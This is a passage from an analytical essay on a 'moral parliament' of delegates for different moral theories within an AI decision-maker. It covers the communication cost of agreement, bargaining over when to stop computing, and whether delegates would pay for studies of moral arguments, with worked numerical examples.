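Agents that share a prior from the start can agree with much less communication. Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two such agents can very probably agree to within ε after exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. In Nayebi's notation, they need about 1/(δε²) messages regardless of the number of states, or about 1,000 messages if ε and δ are both 0.1.

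The agents' reasoning can still take a lot of computation. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) notes that Aaronson reduces taking part in the conversation to computing correct probabilities from the evidence and sampling from them. This step can be NP-hard in a Bayesian network. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) adds that fast agreement does not settle when the agreed estimate is accurate. For example, suppose Alice has seen one coin toss and Rob another, and they want to know whether the two results match. Each estimates the probability at 50%, so they agree immediately, even though they would know the answer if they pooled what they had seen.

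Agreeing on an action can be just as uninformative. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents that tell one another which action they expect to be best until they agree. The value of the action they agree on can fall exponentially with the amount of communication the problem requires. A unanimous vote by delegates with different information would therefore be weak evidence that they had found a good plan.

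### Whether the limits apply to a parliament

Delegates inside one machine can avoid most of these problems. The designer can give them the same prior and let them read the same memory. Both are necessary, because Nayebi's example for the lower bound assumes a common prior, and the difficulty comes from private information. Delegates that share one set of simulated futures have no private forecasts to reconcile.

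The limits apply more directly to Dale and Saad's parliament of separate AI systems. Merging the members' priors and memories would speed up agreement, but it would also remove some of the independence that protects the parliament from a corrupting argument. The members could limit this loss by sharing only the evidence relevant to the proposal they are voting on.

Nayebi's agents also have an easier goal than reaching a moral consensus, because they all estimate the same quantity. Delegates for utilitarianism and for a theory that forbids killing can agree on how many people a plan will kill and save, yet give the plan opposite scores. Letting the delegates exchange more messages won't remove this difference, since neither is mistaken about what its own theory implies.

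A parliament needs to learn only what each theory gains from the plans under consideration, so its members don't have to agree on scores. In the Frank-Wolfe method with twenty theories, the planner receives twenty weights each round and returns one plan with twenty scores. A hundred rounds would involve 4,000 weights and scores, however many plans exist. Communicating the plans and scores is therefore not very hard, though computing them may be.

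### When to stop computing

A machine searching for a better bargain must eventually stop and act. The delegates may disagree about when, because delay is worse under some theories than others. Suppose that after t days of computing, the best plan found so far falls 100/t points short of the ideal under each of two theories. Each day of delay adds 1 point to the loss under the first theory and 4 points under the second, perhaps because the second gives more weight to people who are suffering now. The total loss is smallest after 10 days under the first theory and after 5 days under the second.

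The delegates can treat the stopping time as part of the bargain. If the credences are equal and the ideal plan would give each theory a gain of 100 points with no delay, the Nash solution is to stop after about six days. But to do so, the delegates need to know how fast the plans will improve, and bargaining over the deadline takes time too. The machine could avoid an endless series of negotiations by setting the deadline by a simple rule, such as one based on how quickly plans improved in similar decisions.

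Greater computing power reduces the conflict. If the machine is a thousand times faster, the first theory's preferred stopping time falls from 10 days to about 8 hours, and the second's from 5 days to about 4 hours. Their smallest possible losses fall from 20 and 40 points to about 0.6 and 1.3. But if rivals also become a thousand times faster, so that each day of delay causes a thousand times as much loss, everyone decides sooner and the smallest possible losses return to 20 and 40.

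The machine's behaviour while it deliberates can also favour a theory. If it does nothing, a delegate whose theory ranks inaction first has a reason to keep asking for more analysis. Setting a deadline before the delegates see the agenda would prevent this. For urgent decisions, the machine could take a temporary step that leaves the main options open, such as evacuating a valley before the parliament decides whether to build a dam there.

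### Paying for moral information

Computing could also help the decision-maker learn which moral theory is correct, for instance by finding new arguments. The delegates may have no reason to spend resources on this. Suppose two theories each have 50% credence, and a study of moral arguments will raise one to 70% and lower the other to 30%, with each theory equally likely to gain. Each theory's expected credence after the study is still 50%. For any study, a theory's expected credence afterward equals its current credence, because someone who expected the evidence to make a theory more plausible should already find it more plausible.

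If the parliament divides $100 million in proportion to credence, and each theory's score rises in proportion to its money, both delegates expect the same score with or without the study, so they wouldn't give up any money for it. If extra money brings diminishing returns, they would oppose even a free study. For example, if a theory's score is the square root of its share in millions of dollars, it scores 7.07 for certain without the study and 6.92 on average with it. The delegates could also protect themselves by agreeing beforehand to keep the shares equal whatever the study finds, but then the study would be useless for the decision.

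One possible solution is for each delegate to predict the study's result assuming its own theory is correct. If the first theory is correct, the study has a 70% chance of favouring it, so its expected share is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58%. The second theory's delegate makes the same calculation for its own theory. When scores rise in proportion to money, both would support a study that cost up to about $13.8 million, since 58% of the remaining $86.2 million is $50 million.

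The delegates' assumption about what the study is supposed to investigate affects only how they vote on whether to carry it out. The decision-maker interprets the results and changes the credences. The two expected shares add up to 116%, which is impossible as a single forecast, but the price the delegates would accept is reasonable. If a dollar spent on the correct theory's projects does the same amount of good whichever theory is correct, the decision-maker should also be willing to pay up to $13.8 million, because the study raises the expected share going to the correct theory from 50% to 58%.

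Diminishing returns make the delegates more cautious. In the square-root example, each expects a score of 0.7 × 8.37 + 0.3 × 5.48 = 7.50 with a free study, compared with 7.07 without it, so the most they would pay for the study falls to about $11.1 million. If the procedure gives delegates no reason to want moral information, more computing power doesn't supply one. The missing incentive matters more, however, because a superintelligence could discover far more moral arguments than people can, and the parliament might never ask it to look for them.
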